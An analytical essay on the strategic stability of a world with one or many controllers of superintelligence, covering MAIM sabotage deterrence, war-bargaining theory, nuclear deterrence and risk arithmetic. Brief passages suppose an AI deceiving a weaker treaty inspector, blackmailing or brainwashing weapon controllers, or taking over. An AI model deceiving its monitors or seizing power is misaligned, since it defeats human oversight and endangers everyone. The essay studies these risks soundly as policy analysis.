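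Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM, which was not designed to last for decades, would hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states could move to a system they could verify.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't show that the deterrent would work, because a government can't interrupt a rival's recursive self-improvement in time if it can't see it happening.

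Even with good intelligence, a government would still have to decide when to act. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that MAD has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and argues that MAIM lacks one. A state could exploit this by adding compute and automation gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the recursion is a red line, and that a threat can be vague and still deter. American generals have hinted that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a rival would know that taking down a grid was drastic, while a developer that automates its research a few per cent at a time may never take a step that makes anyone on its side think about war.

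States might also have too little time to stop a rival. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, David Abecassis points out that earlier proposals to bomb illegal data centres assume outsiders can monitor progress and interrupt it before AI becomes smarter than people. He argues that a recursion, in which AI builds better AI, could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that with good inspections states could agree on an earlier red line with a wider margin.

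The most damaging criticism comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if its rivals sabotaged it, so it may have little to lose by racing. Even a one in five chance of finishing before rivals wreck the project is worth taking if failure would leave the state no worse off than giving up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because the threat of sabotage would force it to spend money on defences and might push it towards slower and safer methods. If it pressed on regardless, everyone would know its intentions. This is a good argument for using MAIM to slow a rival down. To deter a determined rival, though, the saboteurs would probably have to threaten something besides the project, which makes escalation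 more likely.

Rehman and colleagues also worry that a government with poor intelligence about its rivals might strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race itself creates this danger and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it. Delaney is less comfortable, because nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and AI infrastructure is so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces that an attack on it might look like part of a larger attack.

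Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence. If it does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, and he adds that even a successful MAIM regime would need good verification to survive for long. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more sceptical. She sees a great deal of hype about how military AI will affect deterrence, and cites the MAIM proposal as an example.

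### Why governments fight when both would rather settle

If MAIM failed, or if rivals reached superintelligence together, several controllers would have to coexist. Wars are destructive, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that sensible governments sometimes fail to reach one mainly because of private information and commitment problems.

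Suppose two governments are disputing something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. If both know they have an even chance of winning, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. But if each privately believes it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both sides 60. They can't resolve this just by telling each other how strong they are, because each would gain by exaggerating. A government with a real advantage may also lose it by proving it. For instance, a secret way into an enemy's command network is worthless once the enemy has seen it.

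AI would make these mistakes more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current methods of assessing it are imprecise and often wrong. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its systems. Each side could then go to war believing that it would probably win.

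A commitment problem can cause a war even if both governments have the same information and agree on what it means. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and a war would leave each of them 10 worse off. They are equally strong today, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting now. Over the next six months, one government will double its strength twice while the other's stays the same, and the rising government's chance of winning a war will go from 50 to 80 per cent. The declining government will then expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so the rising government will be able to offer it 10 and keep the rest. The rising government can promise today to go on sharing equally, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining government therefore fights now, because fighting is worth 40 to it and waiting is worth about 10.

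The rising government could try to make concessions in advance. This works better when power shifts slowly, because the government has years to make them. If the disputed prize yields its benefits over decades, six months of those benefits might be worth 2. Even if the rising government handed over all of that, its rival would still get only about 12 by waiting. Sharing the technology behind the rise would be a more promising concession, since it would keep the balance of power from shifting. But a government that hopes to dominate doesn't want to share the technology, and one that fears its rival may be afraid to.

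### Retaliation that survives a first strike

A government that can still destroy its attacker's cities after a surprise attack has much less to fear from a stronger neighbour. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not take this protection away. He observes that the United States has 14 times as many people as North Korea and thousands more nuclear warheads, yet can't safely invade it. Before nuclear weapons, a country that small would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it.

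A superintelligence would change this only if it let its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be fired, or build an almost perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. If a strike had 5,000 independent steps and each worked 99.99 per cent of the time, they would all work only about 61 per cent of the time. A real attacker would build in some redundancy but couldn't test whether it was enough.

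The intended victim can make an attack even harder. It can add decoys, which Fearon thinks could confuse even very good sensors. It can cut its nuclear forces off from outside networks and check orders against random codes printed on paper. A general can choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and an enemy, however intelligent, could not predict the result without information about the toss. A cyberattack might still disable a command system, but Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system was repaired.

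He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country can deliver a bomb without a missile, perhaps by smuggling it in with illegal drugs. Russia has already worked on Poseidon, a long-range autonomous nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defence. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines to lakes such as Superior and Baikal.

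Fearon allows for one exception, a superintelligence that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's weapons. He does not know what anyone could do about that. He also says nuclear deterrence does not rule out war. It turns a serious crisis into a kind of auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker.

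His argument applies only to controllers that have nuclear weapons. A firm that answered to no government would have no deterrent unless its superintelligence built nuclear weapons or invented an alternative. A bloc of non-nuclear states would also lack nuclear weapons and might have to rely on an ally.

Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They argue that even if a disarming strike is impossible, governments that fear one may be quick to shoot in a crisis. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, likewise argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can really do. Fearon himself expects governments to respond to a threat to their deterrents with new weapons and different ways of controlling them, which could create new dangers.

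The deeper disagreement is about how far anyone can reason about superintelligence. Fearon asks how we can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we can't conceive of, and prefers to ask what it could not do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. They write that nobody could have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Drawing on Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, they compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

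The comparison fits a country without a superintelligence facing a country that has one. It is weaker when both have one, because the defender's system can design decoys and look for weaknesses before the attacker finds them. Fearon's case is therefore strongest among controllers of roughly equal ability. A government facing a rival two years ahead would have to trust that the countermeasures people can think of today would also work against attacks nobody has thought of.

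The "triple risk" in the 2026 paper's title is that a country could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of AI. Reliable obedience would remove most of the risk of losing control, but the risk of war would remain. Competition would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think. A weaker state might automate its decision to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. The paper is cautious about predicting a preventive war, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless research. It considers such a war more likely if one side can see the other's AI improving explosively, and notes that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

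### Knowing whom to punish

An attacker that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American data centres without the United States finding out who did it, because American sensors are good and few countries could carry out such a raid. Cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations are easier to hide, though he adds that attacks small enough to conceal may do less damage. A superintelligence might find attacks that are both damaging and hard to trace, such as designing a disease that looked natural or corrupting a rival's AI so that its advice got slightly worse every month.

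Peace among owners of finished superintelligences depends on the threat of punishment, so a victim has to know who attacked it. MAIM does not require that knowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a state has reason to avoid provoking sabotage whether or not it could identify the saboteur.

The victim also has to be willing to retaliate. Mueller thinks that large attacks are fairly easy to deter, since even a small chance of a nuclear response is frightening. Below some level of damage, though, a nuclear threat is no longer believable. An attacker could try to weaken its rival through many small attacks below that level, none of them worth a war. A victim can improve its position by stating explicitly which attacks it would retaliate against, but then the attacker knows how far it can safely go.

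Uncertainty about hidden attacks might sometimes help. If neither side knows whether the other has broken into its systems, neither can be sure that a complicated military operation will work. Fearon calls this a mild force for peace. It works only if governments realise how vulnerable they are. A government that mistakenly thought nobody had broken into its systems would be overconfident, which is the danger Rendall and colleagues describe.

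### Preventing a sudden jump in power

Which of two controllers reaches superintelligence first matters less than how far apart their capabilities are afterwards. Delaney writes that if Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably remain a great power. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the first developer could win a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities leapt ahead very quickly, because gradual gains would give other states time to build their own superintelligences.

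A leap in AI does not immediately produce an equal leap in military power. Fearon notes that a brilliant idea for a weapon still needs factories, and that an army then has to make thousands of decisions about how to use it. People with conflicting interests make many of those decisions, and more intelligence does not remove the conflicts. Some of these delays would shrink if obedient machines ran a country's factories and staffed its army. Rivals might then have only a few weeks to notice the new weapon and respond.

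Espionage could also keep the gap small, since a government that steals its rival's newest model can catch up without repeating the research. Delaney doubts this would be enough for China, which has less compute and might be unable to compete even with the same model.

The RAND collection includes opposing views on whether slower progress would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else can do. A faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Fearon's 1995 account supports concern about both slow and fast progress, since a long period of ambiguity gives governments more chances to misjudge one another, while a rapid change in power makes it harder to compensate the side that is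 falling behind.

Controllers could also try to prevent jumps by extending MAIM, with each threatening to sabotage any rival that suddenly tried to build a much more capable successor. For this to work, rivals must be able to reach each other's data centres, but each government also needs forces that rivals can't reach, so that it can retaliate. It can have both only if its nuclear weapons are hidden and don't depend on the computers it leaves exposed. If it put its superintelligence in charge of those weapons, an attack on its data centres could look like the first stage of a disarming strike.

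### The attacker's dilemma

Surprise attacks need preparation, which a rival may notice. An intruder has to get every stage of an operation right, while a defender may need to detect only one. The security specialist David Bianco called this the "attacker's dilemma", the opposite of defenders' common complaint that they have to stop every attack while the attacker has to succeed only once. If an operation has ten stages and each carries a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the defender has about a 65 per cent chance of discovering it before it finishes. Richard Bejtlich, another security writer, added in 2009 that people are more likely to notice a large operation than a small one.

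In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell gave cryptographers a way to reason about an adversary who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. If the adversary cheats with probability p, the others catch it with probability at least εp, where ε is the "deterrence factor". With ε at 0.2, an adversary who always cheats faces at least a 20 per cent chance of detection, and one who cheats half the time faces at least 10 per cent.

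To apply this to governments, suppose that cheating brings a gain G if nobody notices and a loss L if somebody does. Cheating then pays when

(1 − ε)G > εL.

If ε, the chance of detecting a cheat, is 0.2, the punishment has to be more than four times as large as the prize to deter cheating. If better monitoring raises ε to 0.5, the punishment only has to be larger than the prize. Rivals can therefore make up for imperfect monitoring with harsher penalties. Defenders can also keep potential cheats uncertain about how good their monitoring is. Anyone working on a secret project could reveal it, as Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes. On this view, peace among several powers does not require a world government, as long as governments can detect preparations for an attack often enough and punish them severely enough.

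Herd accepts that this strengthens the case for a stable world with several AGIs, but he doubts that it would hold for superintelligences. The argument assumes that the victim will survive to punish the attacker, and that others can monitor the places where an attacker might prepare. Herd fears a hidden build-up of factories, perhaps underground or in space, which would escape that monitoring. A sufficiently vicious owner would care little about retaliation that spared the owner, the system's backups and perhaps a few people the owner cared about. The system would also need no human accomplices who might expose it.

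In terms of the formula, Herd expects both ε and L to fall. If L fell to zero, cheating would be worthwhile whenever there was any chance of escaping detection. Rehman and colleagues found the same weakness in MAIM, where a state that loses its project to sabotage may be no worse off than if it had given up the project.

Such a build-up is most vulnerable at the start, because an owner has to launch rockets or dig tunnels before it has anything hidden. Rivals watching for this could act before the factories multiplied. Hiding assets also helps defenders. A government needs a concealed reserve of missiles to retaliate after a first strike, and a superintelligence that could hide factories for an attacker could presumably hide missiles for a victim. Cities are much harder to hide, so an attacker that cared about its own population would still have a great deal to lose. The outcome would therefore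 depend partly on what sort of person or government was in control.

Herd sees one possible way out. AGIs might conclude that preventing superintelligence is in everyone's interest and help their owners enforce a ban. That would restore the first kind of peace, in which no one has a superintelligence.

### Whether AI could make promises believable

AI could help with both problems Fearon identified in 1995. Rendall and colleagues write that AGI could provide information and help monitor arms control agreements, and that it might allow countries to make binding commitments.

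The case for monitoring is stronger. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to help with inspections. Unlike a human inspector, an AI could, in principle, examine a rival's training records, report only whether the rival broke the agreement, and then delete everything it had seen.

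However, both governments would have to trust the inspector, and neither would accept one that the other had built alone. They might build a simple one together and each use their own superintelligence to check it for hidden flaws. Even then, either government might use its superintelligence to deceive the less capable inspector. Inspectors would probably be better at checking physical facts, such as how many chips a building contains, than at judging what a model intends.

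Binding promises are harder to make. Delaney can't easily imagine anything the United States could say or do before becoming dominant that would restrain it afterwards, since other countries could no longer put pressure on it. One possibility he mentions is to use the model's specification, the rules its developer trains it to follow. These could forbid the AI from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build another AI without the same restriction. He suspects the United States might be unwilling to restrict itself this much.

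This solution also conflicts with obedience, because the controller of an entirely obedient superintelligence can order it to break any promise the controller has made. To make a promise binding, the controller would have to permanently accept a system that refused some orders. The controller would then have to prove to its rivals that the system followed this rule and that no unrestricted copy existed. Chip counts and inspections might make a secret copy harder to run, but inspecting known data centres can't prove that there are no others. Such a promise would therefore be most credible if other countries could also limit the computing power available to a hidden copy.

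A government could use the same method to make threats binding. Mueller mentions the strategist Herman Kahn's "doomsday machine", which would retaliate without waiting for a person to decide. An AI that retaliated as threatened, whatever its controller later said, would make a surprise attack less attractive. But a controller could instead order its system to attack unless a rival surrendered some territory, and then give up the power to cancel the order. If the rival had already bound its own system to fight for that territory, neither controller could prevent the war.

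## How the danger changes as the number rises

A third controller could start a war or make a terrible mistake, but it could also punish an attacker. Whether more controllers make the world more dangerous depends on which effect grows faster, and nobody can measure either for superintelligence. The evidence comes from arithmetic, a long dispute among political scientists about how many great powers are safest, and eight decades of living with nuclear weapons.

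### Two ways to count the risk

Suppose that every controller has the same chance p of starting a catastrophe in a given year, whatever the others do. A ruler might go mad, for example, or a test of a new weapon might go wrong. With n controllers, the chance that at least one of them starts a catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.5 per cent (an invented figure), the yearly chance is 1.0 per cent with two controllers, 4.4 per cent with nine and 39.4 per cent with a hundred. Adding controllers has the same effect as adding years, so two controllers over fifty years also give 39.4 per cent.

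A war needs at least two sides, so for wars it makes more sense to count pairs of rivals. Among n controllers there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, which is 1 for two controllers, 36 for nine and 4,950 for a hundred. The hundredth controller alone adds 99 possible wars. If each pair had a 1 per cent chance of going to war in a year, the two methods would agree for two controllers and differ about sevenfold for nine.

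| Controllers | Yearly risk if each has a 0.5% chance of starting a catastrophe | Pairs | Yearly risk if each pair has a 1% chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 9 | 4.4% | 36 | 30.4% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 4,950 | almost 100% |

Both calculations treat the risks as independent, but often they would not be. If a hundred controllers all ran systems with the same hidden flaw, they might all fail on the same day or not at all. The yearly chance of a catastrophe would then be closer to 0.5 per cent than to 39.4 per cent, although the catastrophe would be larger. Crises can also spread. A war between two controllers might draw in ten more, which would make the war much worse but would not change the chance of one starting.

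The formula for pairs also counts every pair as rivals. Britain and France are one of the 36 pairs among today's nuclear powers, and nobody expects them to fight. If nine controllers split into hostile blocs of four and five, only 20 pairs are hostile. If each controller has only two enemies, a hundred controllers form 100 hostile pairs, and the risk of war grows roughly in proportion to the number of controllers instead of its square.

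The most important assumption is that each controller's risk of causing a catastrophe, p, stays the same as the number of controllers, n, rises. Later controllers might be poorer and less careful than the first, which would raise p, or fear of punishment by a larger group might lower it. But to keep the total risk from rising, the average controller's risk has to fall about as fast as the number of controllers grows. With a hundred controllers, the average risk would have to be about one-fiftieth of what it is with two.

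### Two great powers or many

Political scientists debated how many major powers would be safest long before anyone applied the question to AI. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), Kenneth Waltz defended the Cold War arrangement of two dominant powers. The United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a first strike, so neither dared attack the other. Each was also strong enough to restrain its allies, as when the United States forced Britain and France to back down after they seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

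*Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) takes the opposite view, that wars should become rarer and less intense as the number of powers rises above two. In a world of two camps, every dispute sets the same countries against each other. With more powers, a country's opponent on one issue may be its ally on the next, so it has less reason to treat anyone as a permanent enemy.

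They also argued that governments have limited attention. If a country must devote some minimum share of its attention to a rival before it will fight or enter an arms race, extra countries make it harder for any rivalry to reach that level. A government that divides its attention equally can give all of it to a single rival, an eighth to each of eight, and about 1 per cent to each of 99. Waltz thought divided attention was dangerous because governments would misjudge rivals they weren't watching closely. Waltz (2000) later added that uncertainty about other states' strength multiplies with their number, and that it is hard to estimate how strong a coalition is or whether it will hold together. Three powers can split into two opposing camps in three ways, while nine can do so in 255.

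Superintelligence would weaken both arguments about attention. A controller could assign thousands of copies of its system to each rival, so how closely it watched them would depend more on its compute than on its diplomats' patience. The copies might prevent some of the misjudgements Waltz feared, but they could also keep 99 rivalries going at once. Waltz's point about coalitions would be weakened less, because a government may not know whether it will honour an alliance until war comes.

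Deutsch and Singer hoped that a world with more great powers might give humanity some time if governments could slow or control the spread of nuclear weapons, but they did not think that more nuclear powers would be safer. They expected even a balance among many powers to destroy itself eventually, though more slowly than a standoff between two tight blocs. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) describes the same division between two fields. Traditional balance-of-power theorists preferred many powers to two, while arms-control theorists generally saw each new independent nuclear power as a direct threat to stability. Superintelligence is more like the case that worried the arms-control theorists, because each new controller adds another very powerful weapon as well as another independent government.

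Much of the dispute proceeded without data, and Haas (1970) remarked on how many a priori arguments each side had produced. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), tested these arguments on wars among the major powers between 1816 and 1965. He distinguished how power is distributed from whether countries form two hostile alliances, which earlier writers had often confused. He found that wars tended to be smaller when two countries held most of the power. In the twentieth century, war was more likely when alliances formed two hostile camps, though the nineteenth-century data did not fit. Waltz and his opponents could therefore both be partly right. The safest combination would be two dominant powers with loose alliances and many countries on fair terms with both.

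Wayman's explanation depends on whether a great power can do without its allies. In 1914 Germany felt surrounded and could not afford to lose Austria-Hungary, so it backed its ally's quarrel with Serbia and was drawn into a world war. The United States did not need Britain and France in the same way, so it could refuse to join their war at Suez. A controller whose superintelligence ran its own factories and armed forces could also refuse to join an ally's war, but one that depended on an ally for chips might have to fight alongside it. By this reasoning, nine self-sufficient controllers could be less dangerous than five that each needed a partner to survive.

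These findings are correlations from a 150-year period with few great powers and even fewer major wars. The Cold War is a single case, and the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) questions whether American success in it is a good reason to prefer another contest between two powers.

### Stable does not mean peaceful

Game theorists tried to work out how many players could survive in a game of shifting alliances. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, studied games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. He found that a system of two to five players can be stable, that three is the most stable number in one precise sense, and that conflict of interest helps keep the system stable.

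An example makes that last result less surprising. Suppose that anyone with more than half of the world's power can conquer everyone else, and that three controllers hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent. If the strongest absorbs the weakest, it will have 65 per cent and can then conquer the middle one too. The middle controller therefore has good reason to defend the weakest, even if the two are on bad terms.

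But in these models, a system is "stable" if all the participants continue to exist (Van Belle 1998, *Balance of Power and System Stability*). Countries in a stable system can fight repeatedly and lose territory and millions of people, as long as they all survive. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, distinguish systems where no participant's existence is threatened from systems where no participant's resources are threatened. Wagner found at least one distribution of power in each type of system that led to peace as well as survival, but peace depended on how the players shared power as well as on how many there were.

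The balance among three controllers also depends on the middle one seeing an attack coming and reaching the victim in time. If the strongest controller can go from 40 to 60 per cent by inventing something, without conquering anybody, its rivals may never know when they must unite. There is little historical evidence to go on. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* points out that scholars have paid little attention to systems with exactly three great powers because the modern era has no example to study, though many people now think China, Russia and the United States form such a system.

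### Whether more rivals deter an attacker

*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models the race between attack and defence. The model is about AGIs that pursue their own goals and seek power, but the timing would be much the same if governments gave the orders. In the simplest version, the leader defeats a rival if it can prepare an attack in less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defence will be ready after 18 days and will survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the rival will be defeated.

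To dominate the world, the leader has to win this race against every rival. Each additional rival forces it to divide its resources further and gives it another chance to fail. More rivals also mean more possible attackers, so everyone has a stronger reason to spend on defence. Attacking looks even riskier when no one knows who is ahead, because the supposed leader may actually be behind. The paper concludes that one AGI is less likely to defeat all the others when there are more of them.

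This conclusion is about world domination, not how likely war is. In the version with many participants, each AGI places the same value on every outcome in which it survives but fails to disable all its rivals, so an attack that destroyed half the other participants would count the same as no attack. The paper acknowledges that humanity could die as a "civilian casualty" of such conflicts. Its main reason for preferring several superintelligences also has little force if obedience is solved. It supposes that each AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, so a large population would almost certainly contain some friendly ones, whereas a single winner would probably be hostile.

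More rivals can also make a government either more or less likely to attack. Suppose that victory is worth 100, peace 90 and defeat 0, as before, and that a government has a 90 per cent chance of beating any given rival and thinks each rival is 5 per cent likely to strike it. Against one rival, attacking is worth 90 and waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, so it attacks. Against eight rivals, attacking is worth 0.9^8 × 100, or about 43, and waiting is worth 0.95^8 × 90, or about 60, so it waits. But if it thinks each rival is 15 per cent likely to strike, waiting is worth only about 25 and it attacks all eight. Extra rivals favour peace if the government thinks each one is more likely to leave it alone than to lose to it, and they favour war if the reverse is true.

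All this assumes that an attacker has to beat each rival separately. A weapon that disarms one of them might disarm them all, in which case the chance of beating eight would still be close to 90 per cent. Herd's argument for a first strike depends on a weapon like that. Having many defenders is good protection against an army, which can be in only one place at a time, but weaker protection against an attack on a flaw they all share.

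Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents. In *Nuclear Proliferation and the Probability of Nuclear War* (1981), the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that another nuclear power can make deliberate war less likely, because an aggressor has more retaliation to fear, while making accidental war more likely. The total risk could rise or fall, depending partly on how many nuclear powers already exist.

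Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the yearly chance of a deliberate war is 4 per cent divided by the number of controllers, and that each controller adds a 0.2 per cent chance of an accidental one. The total risk is then about 2.4 per cent with two controllers, 1.8 per cent with four, 2.2 per cent with nine and 18 per cent with a hundred. The safest number would be four or five. Different figures would change that number, but if every controller adds a fixed risk of accidents, deterrence can't compensate beyond some point, because the chance of a deliberate war can't fall below zero.

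### What nuclear weapons can show

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make the damage a war would do so plain that even a badly governed state will avoid one, and that a small nuclear force is enough to deter a large one. He wanted the weapons to spread gradually, since a sudden spread would leave countries no time to adjust.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), replied that the organisations controlling the weapons do not behave like one sensible person. Officers may favour preventive war, neglect the expensive work of protecting their missiles from a first strike, or hide accidents from their superiors. New nuclear states may have weak civilian control over the army and little experience of handling warheads. Sagan had found many problems even in the United States. On 25 October 1962, during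 the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At another airfield, faulty wiring sounded the wrong alarm and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

An obedient superintelligence would remove some of Sagan's worries, since it would have no career reason to hide an accident. It might also catch the faulty wiring. But if the organisation it served gave reckless orders, it would carry them out faster and more reliably than soldiers could.

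Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and no one has used one in war since 1945, which partly supports Waltz. But India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969. There have also been several near misses. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system signaled incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

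The record of nuclear peace is too short to show whether going from two nuclear powers to nine made the world safer or more dangerous. There have been at least two nuclear powers for 77 years. Even with a yearly risk of nuclear war of 3.8 per cent, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of no such war in that time. At that rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century would be only about 2 per cent. The present nine powers have coexisted only since North Korea's first test in 2006. By the same standard, twenty years without a nuclear war is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 14 per cent.

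Counting each state's years separately gives a tighter limit, if we assume that the states are equally risky and independent. The nine have held nuclear weapons for about 500 years in total. If each had a 0.5 per cent yearly risk, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been only about 8 per cent. The true risk is therefore probably lower, but it could be a little lower or a hundred times lower. The estimate also has a selection problem, because a war that killed everyone who studies the subject would leave nobody to record it.

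Nuclear near misses provide more data than nuclear wars do, but most of the documented ones involve the United States and the Soviet Union. Those two countries had the largest arsenals and kept thousands of warheads on alert, and historians have had better access to their records than to Pakistan's or North Korea's. This suggests that how a country keeps its weapons may matter as much as how many countries have them. Governments also worked hard to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, so no one has observed a world with thirty or a hundred nuclear powers.

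### A hundred controllers

In another forum discussion, a reader asked Herd whether a hundred intent-aligned AGIs could keep one another in check. In the reader's scenario, most governments might have one, along with some companies and rich individuals, while ordinary people rented limited access. Any one AGI could in theory destroy everything, but the other 99 would oppose it, and together they would prevent anyone from building a system that could escape their control. They would know almost everything about one another, so the weaker side in a dispute would see that it was going to lose and would give way. No controller would hold more than half of the total power, or ideally more than a fifth.

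Herd replied that he wished this were true but thought such a world would be too unstable to last more than a few years. Everyone would want a smarter system, if only for defence, and even controllers who had agreed not to build weapons would find it prudent to design some. Controllers would still be tempted to strike first, and an attacker could make its strike look like a rival's, leading two other controllers to destroy each other.

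His forecast doesn't require the controllers to be very reckless. If each of a hundred controllers has a one in 700 chance of starting a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that they all avoid one for five years is about even. Two controllers with the same yearly risk would have about an even chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 250 years. For a hundred controllers to have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for a century, each controller's yearly risk would have to be about one in 95,000.

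Defenders of the proposal can argue that more controllers make a stronger deterrent, but it would have to be very strong to offset the added number of potential attackers. An attacker with 99 enemies faces far more retaliation than an attacker with one, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model supports the idea that it would struggle to defeat them all. But suppose each controller has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of attempting something catastrophic. With two controllers, if each stops half of the other's attempts, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 0.5 per cent. With a hundred controllers, the other 99 would have to stop 99 per cent of attempts to keep the chance that low.

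The other controllers might be able to stop an attack that takes months and needs visible factories. They would have more trouble with a disease or weapon that one controller could release in a day. Punishment also becomes harder to organise as the number of controllers rises. With two controllers, the victim of a secret attack knows whom to suspect, but with a hundred it has 99 suspects. Each of the others may also hope that somebody else will fight the culprit, especially if the victim was a small country on another continent.

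Sharing information would help with these problems, but the proposal depends on a balance of power that its rule for settling disputes could upset. If the weaker side always gives way, the stronger side gains from every dispute and enters the next one stronger. Someone would also have to enforce the limit of a fifth, perhaps against the most powerful member. Limits on size would do little to protect against accidents or madness, because a controller with a thousandth of the world's power could still release a pandemic.

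Another participant thought the hundred controllers would quickly merge instead of fighting, because advanced technology might make them transparent enough to each other to agree on fair terms. Herd answered that the commitment problem would remain, and that the winner of a war might get nearly everything, so a fair bargain could be hard to distinguish from surrender. A successful merger would replace the hundred controllers with one bloc, which would be an argument for having fewer controllers.

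### Whether anyone has found a ceiling

No one in this debate derives a specific maximum. Herd thinks a stable arrangement is easier to reach with fewer controllers. He expects humanity could survive a handful of them for a time, but he doesn't say how many that is. Wagner showed that a stable system was possible with two to five players, but his game had no accidents or new inventions, and he didn't offer five as a safe limit. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find advantages in larger numbers but warn that more AGI projects would make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems or to disable dangerous ones.

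*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, comes closest to naming a group. It gives about a 25 per cent chance that no nation gains a decisive military advantage this century, 17 per cent that a single nation does, and 58 per cent that there is an existential catastrophe. In the first case, the countries that share power are mostly the nuclear weapons states, which would suggest nine. But the author chooses them because they can threaten one another, and does not argue that a tenth would be too many. In one of the scenarios they build a single superintelligence together in one data centre, which would make them one controller. The odds also do not apply to obedient systems, because the author considers an AI takeover the most likely outcome.

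The danger may not simply rise with the number of controllers, because having only one could carry its own risks. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people, and that one point of failure could bring down everything. It adds that rivals might attack first if they expected one project to take over. Although a world with one controller has no pairs of rivals, the transition from several controllers to one may be the most dangerous step.

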